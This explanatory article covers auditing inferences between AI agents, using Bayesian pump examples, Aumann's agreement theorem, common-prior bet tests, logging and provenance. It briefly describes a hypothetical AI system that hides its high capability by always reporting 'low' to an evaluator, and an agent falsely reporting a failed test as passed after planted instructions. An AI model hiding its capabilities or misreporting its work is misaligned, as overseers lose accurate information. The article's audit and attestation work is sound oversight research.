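# Auditing what AI agents infer from each other's messages

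## What an audit of agents' inferences has to establish

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents in which one agent's output can change what another agent does or knows. When such a system goes wrong, its operators can usually look up the messages the agents sent and the actions they took. It is harder to find out how each agent interpreted the messages, and an audit of inferences is an attempt to do so. The auditor works out what an agent could properly conclude from the messages it received, finds out as far as possible what it did conclude, and checks whether it acted accordingly.

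### Agents, contexts and channels

Most agents now in use run on large language models, which take in text and produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a model inside two layers of software. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, files, memory and other services. At each step the model works from its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its context, which is the text it has been given at that point. Agents that run on the same weights can hold different information because each has its own context. A link between two agents is any channel through which one can affect the other, such as a structured call between programs, a message in ordinary language, or a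 file that both can read and write.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a working example, an experimental mode of the company's programming agent in which a lead session starts several "teammates". Each teammate has its own context window and starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead. It does not receive the lead's conversation history, so it lacks anything the lead learned from its user unless the lead passed it on or left it in the project's files. A role definition can restrict a teammate to certain tools. Agents exchange messages through mailbox files, one per agent, and those with the right tools also read and update a shared task list.

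Teams like this were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues talked to a selection of companies and concluded that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that delegate sub-tasks to parallel workers. They also describe customer-service systems in which a router agent passes a query to a specialist along with the entire original context. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, so there is little for an auditor of inferences to check. Misunderstanding is more likely when agents have different contexts and share only a short message.

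Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version in which the lead agent gave its subagents instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic blamed the vague instruction, and is surely right, but its account covers only what the subagents searched for. The searches alone don't show what the first subagent inferred from the instruction, including whether it considered 2025 and rejected it or never considered it.

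### The pump example

An invented example can introduce the terms that an audit takes from probability theory. A maintenance agent inspects a pump and may send the message "hold" to a second agent, the receiver, which decides whether to stop the pump. The maintenance agent sends "hold" with probability 0.8 if the pump is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. These two numbers make up its *message policy*, the rule, possibly random, that determines what a sender sends in each situation.

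The receiver's *prior* is the probability it assigns to a fault before the message arrives, here 0.5. Its *posterior* is the probability it assigns after taking the message into account. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{hold}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a message is how many times more probable the message is if a claim is true than if it is false. The message "hold" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the claim that the pump is faulty. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, so 1 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. An auditor has to establish the ratio and the prior separately, because the ratio depends only on the sender's policy and the prior is the receiver's.

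(The number 0.8 turns up twice, once as the chance of "hold" given a fault and once as the chance of a fault given "hold". That is an accident of the even prior and the symmetrical policy. In general the two differ, and mixing them up is an easy mistake to make in an audit.)

The receiver can also learn from silence. If it knows that the inspection is over and no "hold" has come, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and the probability of a fault drops to 0.2.

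Stopping the pump costs 4 whatever its condition. Leaving it running costs 10 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound, so the expected cost is 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of a fault. The receiver should stop the pump when 10*p* exceeds 4, or when *p* exceeds 0.4.

| What the receiver has | Probability of a fault | Expected cost of running | Cost of stopping | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
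| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Stop |
| "Hold" | 0.8 | 8 | 4 | Stop |
| No "hold" after the inspection | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Leave running |

The first row matters because at 0.5 the receiver should already stop the pump, so a stop that follows "hold" is poor evidence that the receiver considered the message. Silence is the better test, because a receiver that understands the policy then lets the pump run, while one that ignores the maintenance agent still stops it.

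All this assumes that the receiver knows the message policy. That knowledge is part of its *epistemic state*, which is what an agent knows or believes at a given moment, including about other agents. If a receiver with the same prior of 0.5 thought the maintenance agent sent "hold" at every change of shift, it would have no reason to update on the message. The arithmetic also takes the 0.5 as given. Much of the theory assumes a *common prior*, a single probability distribution that all agents start from before they update on their private information, but agents with different prompts and histories may not share one.

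### Three questions with separate answers

An audit has to establish what each message permits its receiver to infer. A *permitted inference* is a conclusion that the message supports, given what the receiver already had, whether or not the receiver draws it. It can be much weaker than what the sender knows. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. There are two connector types, and the order and the delivery are each equally likely to be either type, independently of each other. If each agent reports its probability that the order and the delivery match, each reports 50%, whatever it saw. The report is equally probable whether the connectors match or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it permits no inference about whether they match. If the agents had exchanged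 the connector types instead, both would have known the answer. An auditor who looked only for false or overconfident statements would find nothing wrong with either agent, because both reports are correct.

An audit has to establish what the receiver inferred. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and a second agent knew which entry the team needed. A third party, the model Qwen3.5-27B, received the complete table in a compact code, along with the query, and had to give the answer. That was enough to determine the answer with certainty, but the model got 3 of 25 cases wrong. With the same prompts and a reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) instead of 4,096, it got all 25 right. Three misses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a receiver can get a complete message and still fail to reach the definite conclusion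 it supports.

An audit also has to establish whether the receiver's actions fit what it inferred. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid presented as text. In three cases where it walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the direction was blocked but chose it anyway. These cases are illustrations, and the researchers questioned the model in a separate pass, so its report may not reflect what produced the move. Still, no other agent was involved, so the errors did not come from miscommunication between agents. Okcu and colleagues distinguish three faults, any of which can lead a model to walk into a wall: a wrong belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong outcome, and a failure to turn sound beliefs and preferences into a choice.

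The pump example shows how an action log can mislead. If the receiver puts the probability of a fault at 0.3 after "hold" and leaves the pump running, its action fits its belief and the error is in the inference. If it makes the same wrong inference but stops the pump, it takes the action the message called for only because it also fails to act on its belief. An audit that checked only outcomes would miss both mistakes.

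A receiver that arrives at 0.8 and leaves the pump running has failed to act on its belief only if it accepts the stated costs. If it assumed that a stoppage costs 9, leaving the pump on at an expected cost of 8 would be the right choice. Language models may not act on the costs they are given. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models the same decisions in three equivalent forms: as a probability threshold, as the relative costs of two kinds of error, and as a bet. (For the pump, a needless stop wastes 4 and a missed fault costs 6 more than a stop would have, so the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is again 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4.) Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds the instructions implied. The weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording and were often higher when the action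 was a bet. So an auditor can't assume that a receiver uses a threshold of 0.4 just because its instructions imply it.

A further complication arises when the auditor constructs the belief that agents' decisions are checked against. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents playing Werewolf, a hidden-role game in which some players have reason to lie. A program outside the agents kept a running estimate of who held which role, and the researchers compared each key decision with the one recommended on the basis of that estimate. The two agreed only about 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn that a deviation is not necessarily an error, because the agent may have picked up something in the conversation that justified it, or may have been bluffing. One could add that the agents may have believed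 something different from the program's estimate. Game results don't help much either. The villagers' side won more often when agents were shown the estimates (a win rate of 0.390, up from 0.205, over 200 paired games), but agreement was so low that the researchers do not credit the content of the estimates for the increase.

### What "belief" means for a language model

So far "belief" has meant a number that an agent arrives at and acts on, which is nearly enough for auditing. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs, which it defines as evidence-based commitments that are "stored, updated, queried, and allowed to influence downstream action". The paper calls this an engineering abstraction and does not claim that language models have beliefs as people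 do. The definition suits an audit well because each part of it can be checked: what changed, what evidence supported the change, how reliable the source was, and whether the change should persist or spread to other agents.

Whether a model believes anything in a fuller sense is disputed. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), most philosophers treat belief as an attitude towards the truth of a proposition but disagree about what having that attitude consists in. Representationalists think it consists in having an internal representation, while dispositionalists think it consists in a pattern of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs according to every viable theory based only on behavioural and cognitive dispositions, or on whether an observer can interpret a system as having beliefs. Some versions of these theories might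 also attribute beliefs to thermometers. The argument does not work for theories that also require dispositions to conscious experience. An auditor does not need to settle this dispute, because the pump case does not depend on it.

The working sense is still useful only if it predicts something. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a subjective probability has no testable content unless it is related to what the agent does. In the paper's medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions revealed information about the patient that their reported probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the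 time, where chance is 50%; for weaker models, they were much less accurate. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the number is a belief.

An audit therefore distinguishes a *stated belief*, which is what an agent says it believes when asked, from an *attributed belief*, which the auditor ascribes to the agent and then has to test against its behaviour. Both kinds belong to a particular running instance at a given moment. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case was due to the line of reasoning the model happened to have produced before answering. A finding about what "the model" believes would average over the differences that matter between two agents running on the same weights.

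### The order of the steps

The order of an audit follows from what each step needs and from what it could spoil.

1. State the question. Name the agent, the moment and the claim: for instance, what probability of a fault the receiver held just after "hold" arrived, and whether its next action fitted that probability.
2. Secure the record of what each agent sent, received and already had in its context. This comes before anyone questions the agents, because a question asked in the live conversation becomes part of the context under examination. An auditor therefore uses an *out-of-band query*, put to a copy of the agent so that neither question nor answer enters the real conversation.
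3. Compute the permitted inferences from the message policy and the receiver's prior. Doing this before looking at the receiver's conclusions keeps them from colouring the standard that the auditor will hold them to.
4. Measure the actual inferences, by asking copies of the agent or by reading the model's internal activity.
5. Test those inferences against behaviour. One method is *replay*, which means running an agent again from a saved point with the same or an edited history. If the auditor takes "hold" out of the history and leaves in the finished inspection, a receiver that had relied on the message should now let the pump run.
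6. Locate the failure: in the message, in the sender's choice of evidence, in the receiver's use of it, or in the step from belief to action. A pump left running after "hold" is compatible with any of these, and only the earlier steps can narrow them down.

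## What changes when the agents do not share a prior

Suppose two agents watch the same pump, and one puts the probability of a fault at 0.80 while the other puts it at 0.31. If they started from the same prior, either one agent has information that the other lacks or one of them has made a mistake. But if they started from different priors, both may have reasoned soundly from the same message. So an auditor needs to find out whether the agents shared a prior before treating their disagreement as a sign of missing information or a mistake.

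### The agreement theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the classic result on shared priors in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* is a demanding condition because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A number posted in a channel that both agents read, and that both know they both read, comes close to meeting this condition, but a private message that may not have arrived doesn't.

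The proof is short. List every state the world might be in, and group together the states that agent 1 cannot tell apart, so that agent 1 always knows which group it is in and nothing finer. Do the same for agent 2. If the two posteriors for an event *A* are common knowledge, then there is a set of states *C*, containing the true one, which consists of whole groups of agent 1's and also of whole groups of agent 2's. Everywhere in *C* agent 1's posterior is the same number, *q*₁, and agent 2's is the same number, *q*₂. (If it varied, somebody somewhere along the chain of "knows that the other knows" would have to allow for a different number.) The probability of *A* given *C* is a weighted average of its probabilities in agent 1's groups. Those all equal *q*₁, so the average does too. The same reasoning for agent 2 gives *q*₂, and therefore

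$$q_1 = P(A \mid C) = q_2.$$

The argument relies on the common prior when it uses the same *P* for both agents. If their priors differ, it shows only that *q*₁ is *P*₁(*A* | *C*) and *q*₂ is *P*₂(*A* | *C*), which need not be equal.

Aumann's one-sentence statement also leaves out four conditions that the proof needs. The agents must have common knowledge that they share a prior, that each of them updates by conditioning on what it learns, that each updates only on things that are true, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. If any of these conditions is weakened in a fairly natural way, agents with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's probabilities can still disagree. Teams of language-model agents can easily break at least two of the conditions. Two copies of one model may start with the same prior without either having any way to know it, and an agent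 that takes a false search result as fact has updated on something untrue.

### Agreement by exchanging probabilities

The theorem describes agents who already have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how agents with a common prior might reach that point by taking turns to announce their probabilities, each revising their own after hearing the other's. Such a dialogue always ends with the agents in agreement, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) summarise the result.

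Each agent revises its number by working out what the other must have seen to announce the number it did, not by haggling. A small example shows how much an agent can learn this way. There are nine equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 9, and the pump is faulty only in 3 and 4. Agent A can tell whether the true situation is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Agent B can tell whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Both agents know all this, but neither knows that the true situation is 1.

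1. A announces 1/3, because one of its three remaining situations is a fault. A would have announced 1/3 from 4–6 as well, so B learns only that 7–9 is out, which it already knew.
2. B announces 1/2. From 5–8 it would have announced 0, so B's number places the situation in 1–4.
3. A announces 1/3 again. Had the situation been 4, A would by now have worked that out and announced 1. B can therefore rule out 4.
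4. B announces 1/3, and the two agree.

A sent the same message twice. B learned nothing from it the first time and moved from 1/2 to 1/3 the second time. An auditor who worked out the permitted inference from the wording alone, ignoring when each message was sent, would get one of the two wrong. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that, for any number of steps *n*, two agents can keep repeating their conflicting numbers for *n* − 1 steps and then agree at the last. A log of two agents restating their positions is therefore weak evidence that neither is learning from the other.

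Agents can agree without having pooled their evidence. In Chu and Shen's connector task, where each agent reported a 50% chance that order and delivery matched, the agents agreed at once and would have stayed at 50% forever, although their combined information was enough to tell whether the two matched. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare, and with probability 1 the agents reach in a single step the conclusion they would have reached by exchanging their information directly. The connector case depends on an exact tie. If one type of connector were slightly more common, the first report would be a little above or below 50% and would reveal what the agent saw. But if agents write their probabilities in round numbers, 50.1% and 49.9% both become 50%, which restores the tie.

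### Differences about the world and about the sender

Two receivers of the maintenance agent's "hold" can't use any of this machinery if one has a prior of 0.5 and the other 0.1. Both know that "hold" has a likelihood ratio of 4. The first reaches 0.80, as before. The second's odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or 0.31. With the threshold at 0.4, the first stops the pump and the second leaves it running, and neither has made an error. Any receiver with a prior below 1/7 should leave the pump running after one "hold".

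A third receiver starts with a prior of 0.5 that the pump is faulty but has the maintenance agent's policy backwards. It assumes the agent sends "hold" with probability 0.2 when the pump is faulty and 0.8 when it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and the message lowers its probability of a fault to 0.2. Like the receiver with the low prior, it leaves the pump running, so the two look the same in the action log.

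Further evidence separates them. The table adds what each receiver should believe if the inspection ends in silence, and if a second, independent inspection also ends in "hold".

| Receiver | Prior | Ratio it assigns to "hold" | After "hold" | After silence | After two "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even prior | 0.5 | 4 | 0.80, stop | 0.20, run | 0.94, stop |
| Low prior | 0.1 | 4 | 0.31, run | 0.03, run | 0.64, stop |
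| Reversed policy | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.20, run | 0.80, stop | 0.06, run |

The low-prior receiver disagrees about the state of the world, and more messages bring it closer to agreement. They have the opposite effect on the reversed-policy receiver, because it disagrees about how the sender behaves. The reversed-policy receiver also stops the pump when it receives no message, which the low-prior receiver never does. An auditor who can replay the agents can therefore easily tell the two apart.

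An auditor cannot establish that receivers share a prior by asking each one beforehand how likely a fault is. The even-prior and reversed-policy receivers would both answer 0.5, but they do not share a prior in the theorem's sense, which covers everything the agents are uncertain about, including which message will arrive. One receiver gives "faulty, and 'hold' arrives" a probability of 0.4, while the other gives it 0.1.

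### Differences about what the words mean

The word "hold" is also ambiguous. It can mean "hold the pump" (stop it) or "hold your course" (carry on). A receiver that takes the second reading ends up at 0.2, as does the receiver with the reversed policy, but it needs a clearer message, while the receiver with the reversed policy needs better information about how the maintenance agent behaves.

In *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, Halpern and Kets (2014) model agents who share a language but may interpret its statements differently. Such agents can agree to disagree even with a common prior. Suppose that, after the inspection, two agents both assign probability 0.31 to a cracked casing, 0.49 to a worn seal and 0.20 to a sound pump. If only the first agent counts a worn seal as a fault, it will put the probability of a fault at 0.80 and the second will put it at 0.31. An auditor who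 compares only these two answers will wrongly report that the agents disagree about the pump's condition.

In one version of the model, each agent assumes its own interpretation is common knowledge because it does not occur to the agent that any other is possible. If asked whether the sender means the same thing by "faulty", such an agent would sincerely say yes whether or not that was true. An auditor would learn more by giving each agent, separately, the same list of specific conditions and asking which ones count as faulty. Halpern and Kets also prove that any formula that can hold in a model with ambiguity can hold in some model without it, so formally one can always avoid modelling ambiguity. They still recommend modelling it directly, which seems right for an auditor who has to recommend a repair.

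### Learning from a sender whose prior is unknown

So far the maintenance agent has sent a signal with known probabilities. Agents often send conclusions instead, such as "80% likely to be faulty". To use such a report, a receiver has to know the sender's prior so that it can separate out the sender's evidence. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is the reported odds divided by the sender's prior odds. If the sender's prior was 0.5, its evidence had a ratio of 4. If the prior was 0.1, the ratio was 36. If the prior was 0.8, the ratio was 1, and the report only repeats the prior. From the same report, a receiver whose own prior is 0.1 should therefore end at 0.31, 0.80 or 0.10 respectively.

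The economists Rajiv Sethi and Muhamet Yildiz have studied this problem for people who cannot see one another's priors, or "perspectives". In their model, each person chooses whose opinion to observe, weighing how well informed a source is against how well she understands it. Observing somebody's opinions also reveals something about that person's perspective, so familiar sources become easier to learn from. A lead agent has no such history with a newly started subagent. The simplest remedy is for agents to send what they observed, or at least their probability before and after observing it.

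### Testing for a common prior with bets

An auditor often has the agents' posteriors but not their priors. Bets can be used to test whether the posteriors could have come from a common prior. For example, if a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if the pump is faulty, an agent that assigns probability 0.80 to a fault expects to gain 0.25 by buying it, and an agent that assigns 0.31 expects to gain 0.24 by selling it. If their probabilities are common knowledge, each also knows that the other expects to gain.

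A buyer and a seller with a common prior can't both expect to gain from a trade whatever they observe. The buyer's gain is the seller's loss in every state, so their expected gains under any single probability distribution add up to zero. Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg each proved versions of the converse between 1994 and 2000. With finitely many states, if no common prior exists, then there is a bet, with payments that sum to zero in every state, from which every agent expects to gain, whatever it has observed. Samet's proof is geometrical. Each agent has a set of priors that could have produced its posteriors. If two agents' sets have no member in common, a flat boundary separates them, and the coefficients of that boundary are the payments of the bet.

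The test assumes a good deal:

- The probabilities have to be common knowledge. If the agents hold 0.80 and 0.31 privately, an offer to sell at 0.55 is itself evidence, and the buyer should reconsider.
- Each agent has to value the stake in proportion to its size, and equally in every state. An agent that pays for breakdowns might buy the ticket as insurance, whatever it believes.
- The agents have to agree on what settles the bet. The two agents who differed over worn seals would both like the price of 0.55 until somebody defined "faulty".
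- The probabilities have to be ones the agent would act on. Smolin and Wilder's finding that weaker models often used a higher threshold when a decision took the form of a bet is a reason to calculate the bets from stated probabilities rather than offer them to the agents.

The test is also much better at refuting a common prior than at confirming one. A single bet that meets the conditions is enough to refute a common prior. Failing to find such a bet on the pump's condition proves little, because the theorem covers bets on anything the agents are uncertain about, including each other's messages. Finding one doesn't show whether the agents differ about the pump or about the maintenance agent.

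### Whether language-model agents meet the conditions

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that two agents running on the same weights only superficially resemble the reasoners in Aumann's theorem, even though they can read each other's output in full. Overlapping training data doesn't give models a shared prior, because the closest thing a model has to a prior is in its weights, which also depend on the architecture, the random starting point and later fine-tuning. Models also answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which a Bayesian reasoner would not do.

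Konigsberg's main objection is that the theorem is about beliefs, and language models have none of the required kind. In his view, a model that writes "the probability of rain is 70%" has produced a likely string of text without assigning a probability of 0.7 to rain, and when it "changes its mind" in a debate, only its input has changed. He defines genuine disagreement as the result of conditioning a shared prior on different evidence, so it indicates that one party knows something the other does not. When outputs differ because of different models or random sampling, he calls this *pseudo-disagreement* and concludes that it gives no reason to revise a view of the world.

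A model run twice on the same prompt can give different answers from the same evidence, as Smolin and Wilder found in repeated runs. So before calling 0.80 and 0.31 a disagreement, an auditor should rerun each agent several times from the same saved context and check that the gap between the agents is larger than the spread across each agent's own runs.

The rest of the argument is less convincing for agents that work in teams. Konigsberg says that language-model agents have no private information, and supports this with the example of two copies given the same prompt. But if teammates have separate context windows and only one has opened the inspection log, they hold different evidence about the pump in the sense the theorem requires. His conclusion that pseudo-disagreement is empty also seems too strong. An output needs only a likelihood ratio above 1 to count as evidence for a claim. A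 thermometer's reading can be evidence even though the thermometer has no beliefs, and so can the answer of a differently trained model. For the same reason, calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true, can partly substitute for a common prior.

### What agents can achieve without a common prior

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how much agents would need to communicate to approximately agree. *N* agents consider *M* tasks. Each task has *D* possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1 that the agents estimate. They count as agreeing when, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates lie within ε of each other.

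The *prior distance*, ν, measures how far apart the agents' priors are. For two agents with one prior each, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. If each state combines the pump's condition and the message, the distance from the even-prior receiver is 0.8 for the low-prior receiver and 1.2 for the reversed-policy receiver. If the states cover only the pump's condition, the reversed-policy receiver's distance is 0, so whether the measure detects a disagreement about the sender depends on the choice of states.

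Nayebi's lower bounds give the least communication that the worst cases require, up to a constant factor. Any method of communicating needs on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. For a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can shift the likelihoods only by a limited factor and the agents first establish a common prior by a set procedure, the bound rises to

$$M N^2 \,[\,D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\,].$$

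The number of states, *D*, now matters in proportion to how far apart the agents' priors were at the start. Nayebi notes that *D* is usually exponentially large in practice. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about a plant make 1,024 states.

There is also an upper bound. The agents exchange their estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then reason from that prior until they agree, and the whole process takes at most on the order of

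$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages. Going from 2 agents to 20 multiplies the last term by ten million. (The upper bound counts messages and the lower bounds count bits, so the two are not directly comparable.)

This guarantee does not seem to cover the two receivers at 0.80 and 0.31. Nayebi's proof relies on disagreement always producing a message that lets its receiver rule out a state. If both receivers heard "hold" and each knows the other's prior, neither has any private information left, so each can predict the other's number exactly. If they only condition on what they hear, they will repeat 0.80 and 0.31 indefinitely. To agree, they would need new evidence about the pump or a decision to adopt a compromise prior, and such a decision is not learning from messages. The framework also assumes common knowledge of which states each agent can tell apart, which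 teammates lack when they can't see each other's contexts.

A more modest aim is for agents to predict each other correctly. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that play the same game repeatedly and see each other's moves. The agents don't need a common prior, but each agent's beliefs about the others' play must contain a "grain of truth". This condition, from earlier economic theory, means roughly that an agent must not rule out anything that can actually happen. With Bayesian updating, the agents' forecasts then converge on what the others do. Kang proves that, in all but an excluded class of games, agents that also respond well enough to their forecasts eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, a pattern in which no agent could gain by changing strategy alone.

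In the pump example, a receiver that starts with 99% on the reversed policy and only 1% on the true one can still come to favor the true policy, provided it finds out afterwards whether each pump was faulty. Each pump on which "hold" or silence was right multiplies the odds of the true policy by 4, and each pump on which it was wrong divides them by 4. Once the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by four, the odds have grown 256-fold and the receiver gives the true policy 72%. Without the initial 1%, the grain of truth, the receiver would keep giving the true policy zero probability however many pumps it saw.

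Kang's guarantee covers only play that occurs. Two agents can come to predict each other perfectly and still disagree about what either would do in a situation that never arises. The supporting simulations are also an easy test for agents with different priors, because they used a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, playing against copies of itself in five games.

### Writing down who believes what

When agents have different models of the situation, an auditor needs a notation that keeps those models separate. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) provides one. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with links showing what each agent observes before it decides. Ordinarily, every agent knows the whole diagram. The incomplete-information version has a set of possible diagrams, one of them marked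 as correct. Each diagram comes with every agent's probabilities over the whole set, so it describes both the situation and what the agents believe about it, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Agents must be certain of their own beliefs, but there is no common prior.

In their example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. The system reports its capability as high or low. The evaluator can already see the capability and wants to know whether the system is honest. The evaluator gains 1 by deploying an honest system, loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one, and gets 0 for not deploying. The system gains 1 if deployed and loses 1 if not. In the correct diagram, the system's best policy is to report honestly. But the system believes that the evaluator can't see its capability and wants to screen out high capability,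 and that this is common knowledge. Given these beliefs, its best policy is always to report "low".

A highly capable system therefore hides its capability and the evaluator declines to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium in either diagram. In the other nine cases out of ten, the capability is low, the report is true, and the evaluator deploys the system. The false belief is present in every case but affects the result in only one out of ten, so an auditor who sampled a handful of runs could easily miss it.

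Foxabbott and colleagues show that equilibria still exist in these models but consider them often unrealistic, because they conflict with common knowledge that everyone is rational. Their alternative limits how deep the beliefs about beliefs go. It works out the best response at the deepest level first, then moves up one level at a time to the real decision. An auditor can use this method to predict what the reversed-policy receiver will do, by writing down the receiver's version of the maintenance agent and computing the best action against it.

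The auditor still has to supply the diagrams, including the one marked correct. Foxabbott and colleagues say that one can also read that diagram as the modeller's own beliefs. If the auditor took the maintenance agent's 0.8 and 0.2 from its instructions instead of counting the messages it sent, the receiver with the "reversed" policy may have been correct.

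## Recording what each agent sent, received and already knew

An auditor can count the maintenance agent's messages, or find out what the receiver knew when it read one, only if someone started keeping a record before anything went wrong. Most of the information that belongs in the record is easy to save while the system runs but hard to recover afterwards.

### One message in two contexts

Suppose a message log shows that the maintenance agent inspected the pump and sent "hold" at 13:50, and that the receiver read the message at 14:02 but left the pump running. If the receiver's context held only its instructions before it read the message, and it started with a 0.50 probability of a fault, it should have raised that probability to 0.80 and stopped the pump.

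Suppose the receiver's context also held a tool result showing that a technician had replaced the pump with a reconditioned spare at 13:55, and that one spare in five is faulty. The message was about the old pump, so the probability that the spare is faulty is still 0.2. The expected cost of running it is 2, and the receiver was right to leave it on. The message log is the same in both cases.

The order of events matters too. If the technician had made the swap at 13:45, "hold" would have been about the spare. The odds of a fault would have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, and at 0.5 the receiver should have stopped the pump. But the receiver could only work this out if its context contained the times. If it knew about the swap but gave each order an even chance, the probability of "hold" was 0.65 with a faulty spare (midway between 0.5 and 0.8) and 0.35 with a sound one (midway between 0.5 and 0.2).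 The right answer was then

$$P(\text{spare faulty} \mid \text{hold}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.65}{0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.8 \times 0.35} \approx 0.32,$$

which is below the threshold of 0.4. An auditor who took the times from a server log and held the receiver to 0.5 would be blaming it for ignoring something it never had.

### What the record has to hold

The most important item is the exact text that went into the model at each step. The harness puts this text together from the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), its role, descriptions of its tools, memory, tool results and incoming messages. The best place to capture it is the call to the model, because by then the harness has finished adding and cutting. Several other things are easy to lose:

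- **Truncation.** When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness drops or summarises the older part. If "hold" was in the part it dropped, the agent no longer had the message when it decided, although a full transcript would suggest that it did. The record should include any summary, since the model read that instead.
- **Delivery.** A message can wait in a mailbox file, so the auditor needs the time of sending and also the step at which the message entered the receiver's context.
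- **Memory and shared files.** A file's name is not enough, because another agent may have edited the file since. The record needs the version that the agent read.
- **Silence.** When no "hold" came, the record has to show whether the receiver could know that the inspection was over.
- **The sender's situation.** Without what the maintenance agent had observed each time it sent "hold" or stayed silent, nobody can check its message policy against its behaviour.
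- **The model version and sampling settings**, such as how much randomness the model used in choosing words and how long it could reason. Chu and Shen's receiver stopped making errors once it had a longer reasoning limit, so a replay with the wrong limit could make an error disappear.

The record also has to identify senders reliably. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alaskar, 2026) shows that a log can record the wrong sender if the system takes the sender's identity from the message instead of from credentials.

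### Telling an independent report from a repetition

Three agents each tell a receiver that a pump has a fault. The receiver's prior probability of a fault is 0.1, and each report, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the agents inspected the pump independently, the ratios multiply to 64 and the probability of a fault rises to 0.88. If one agent inspected it and the other two repeated what they had heard, the combined ratio is still 4 and the probability is 0.31. The receiver should stop the pump in the first case and leave it running in the second. An auditor who can't tell the cases apart may count the same evidence three times.

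The remedy is to give every observation and claim an identifier, and to store with each claim the identifiers of the observations and claims it is based on. These links lead back to the original observations, which Li and colleagues call provenance roots. Their system treats sources with the same root as one body of evidence. If the information about a source is missing or contradictory, the system marks the source's origin as unknown and checks further before making an important change.

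An agent's own list of sources can be wrong, but auditors can check it against the saved contexts. If the first report was in the second agent's context when that agent wrote its own, the second report may repeat the first, whatever sources it lists. If neither the first report nor anything derived from it was there, the second agent can't have copied it. Even then, the reports may not be independent, because they could share an error, for example if both agents read the same faulty sensor or run on the same model and misread the same gauge.

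### Proof-carrying messages

Links between claims don't show that the original event took place. An agent may report that a failed test passed because someone planted instructions in its input or the model made a mistake. The agent's signature doesn't help, since an agent with its own key can sign a false statement. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes a protocol in which a party other than the sender writes the evidence.

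1. Before an agent uses a tool, it asks a separate service, the *attesting signer*, for permission. The signer records its decision in a log that the agent cannot write to. If a person has to approve the action, the signer records the request and the answer as well.
2. The tool runs. If a trusted program outside the agent runs it and reports the result, the signer marks the result as attested. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
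3. The agent composes a message containing up to eight claims. It can attach records from the log to each claim, with a short series of hashes (digital fingerprints) showing that the records really are in the log.
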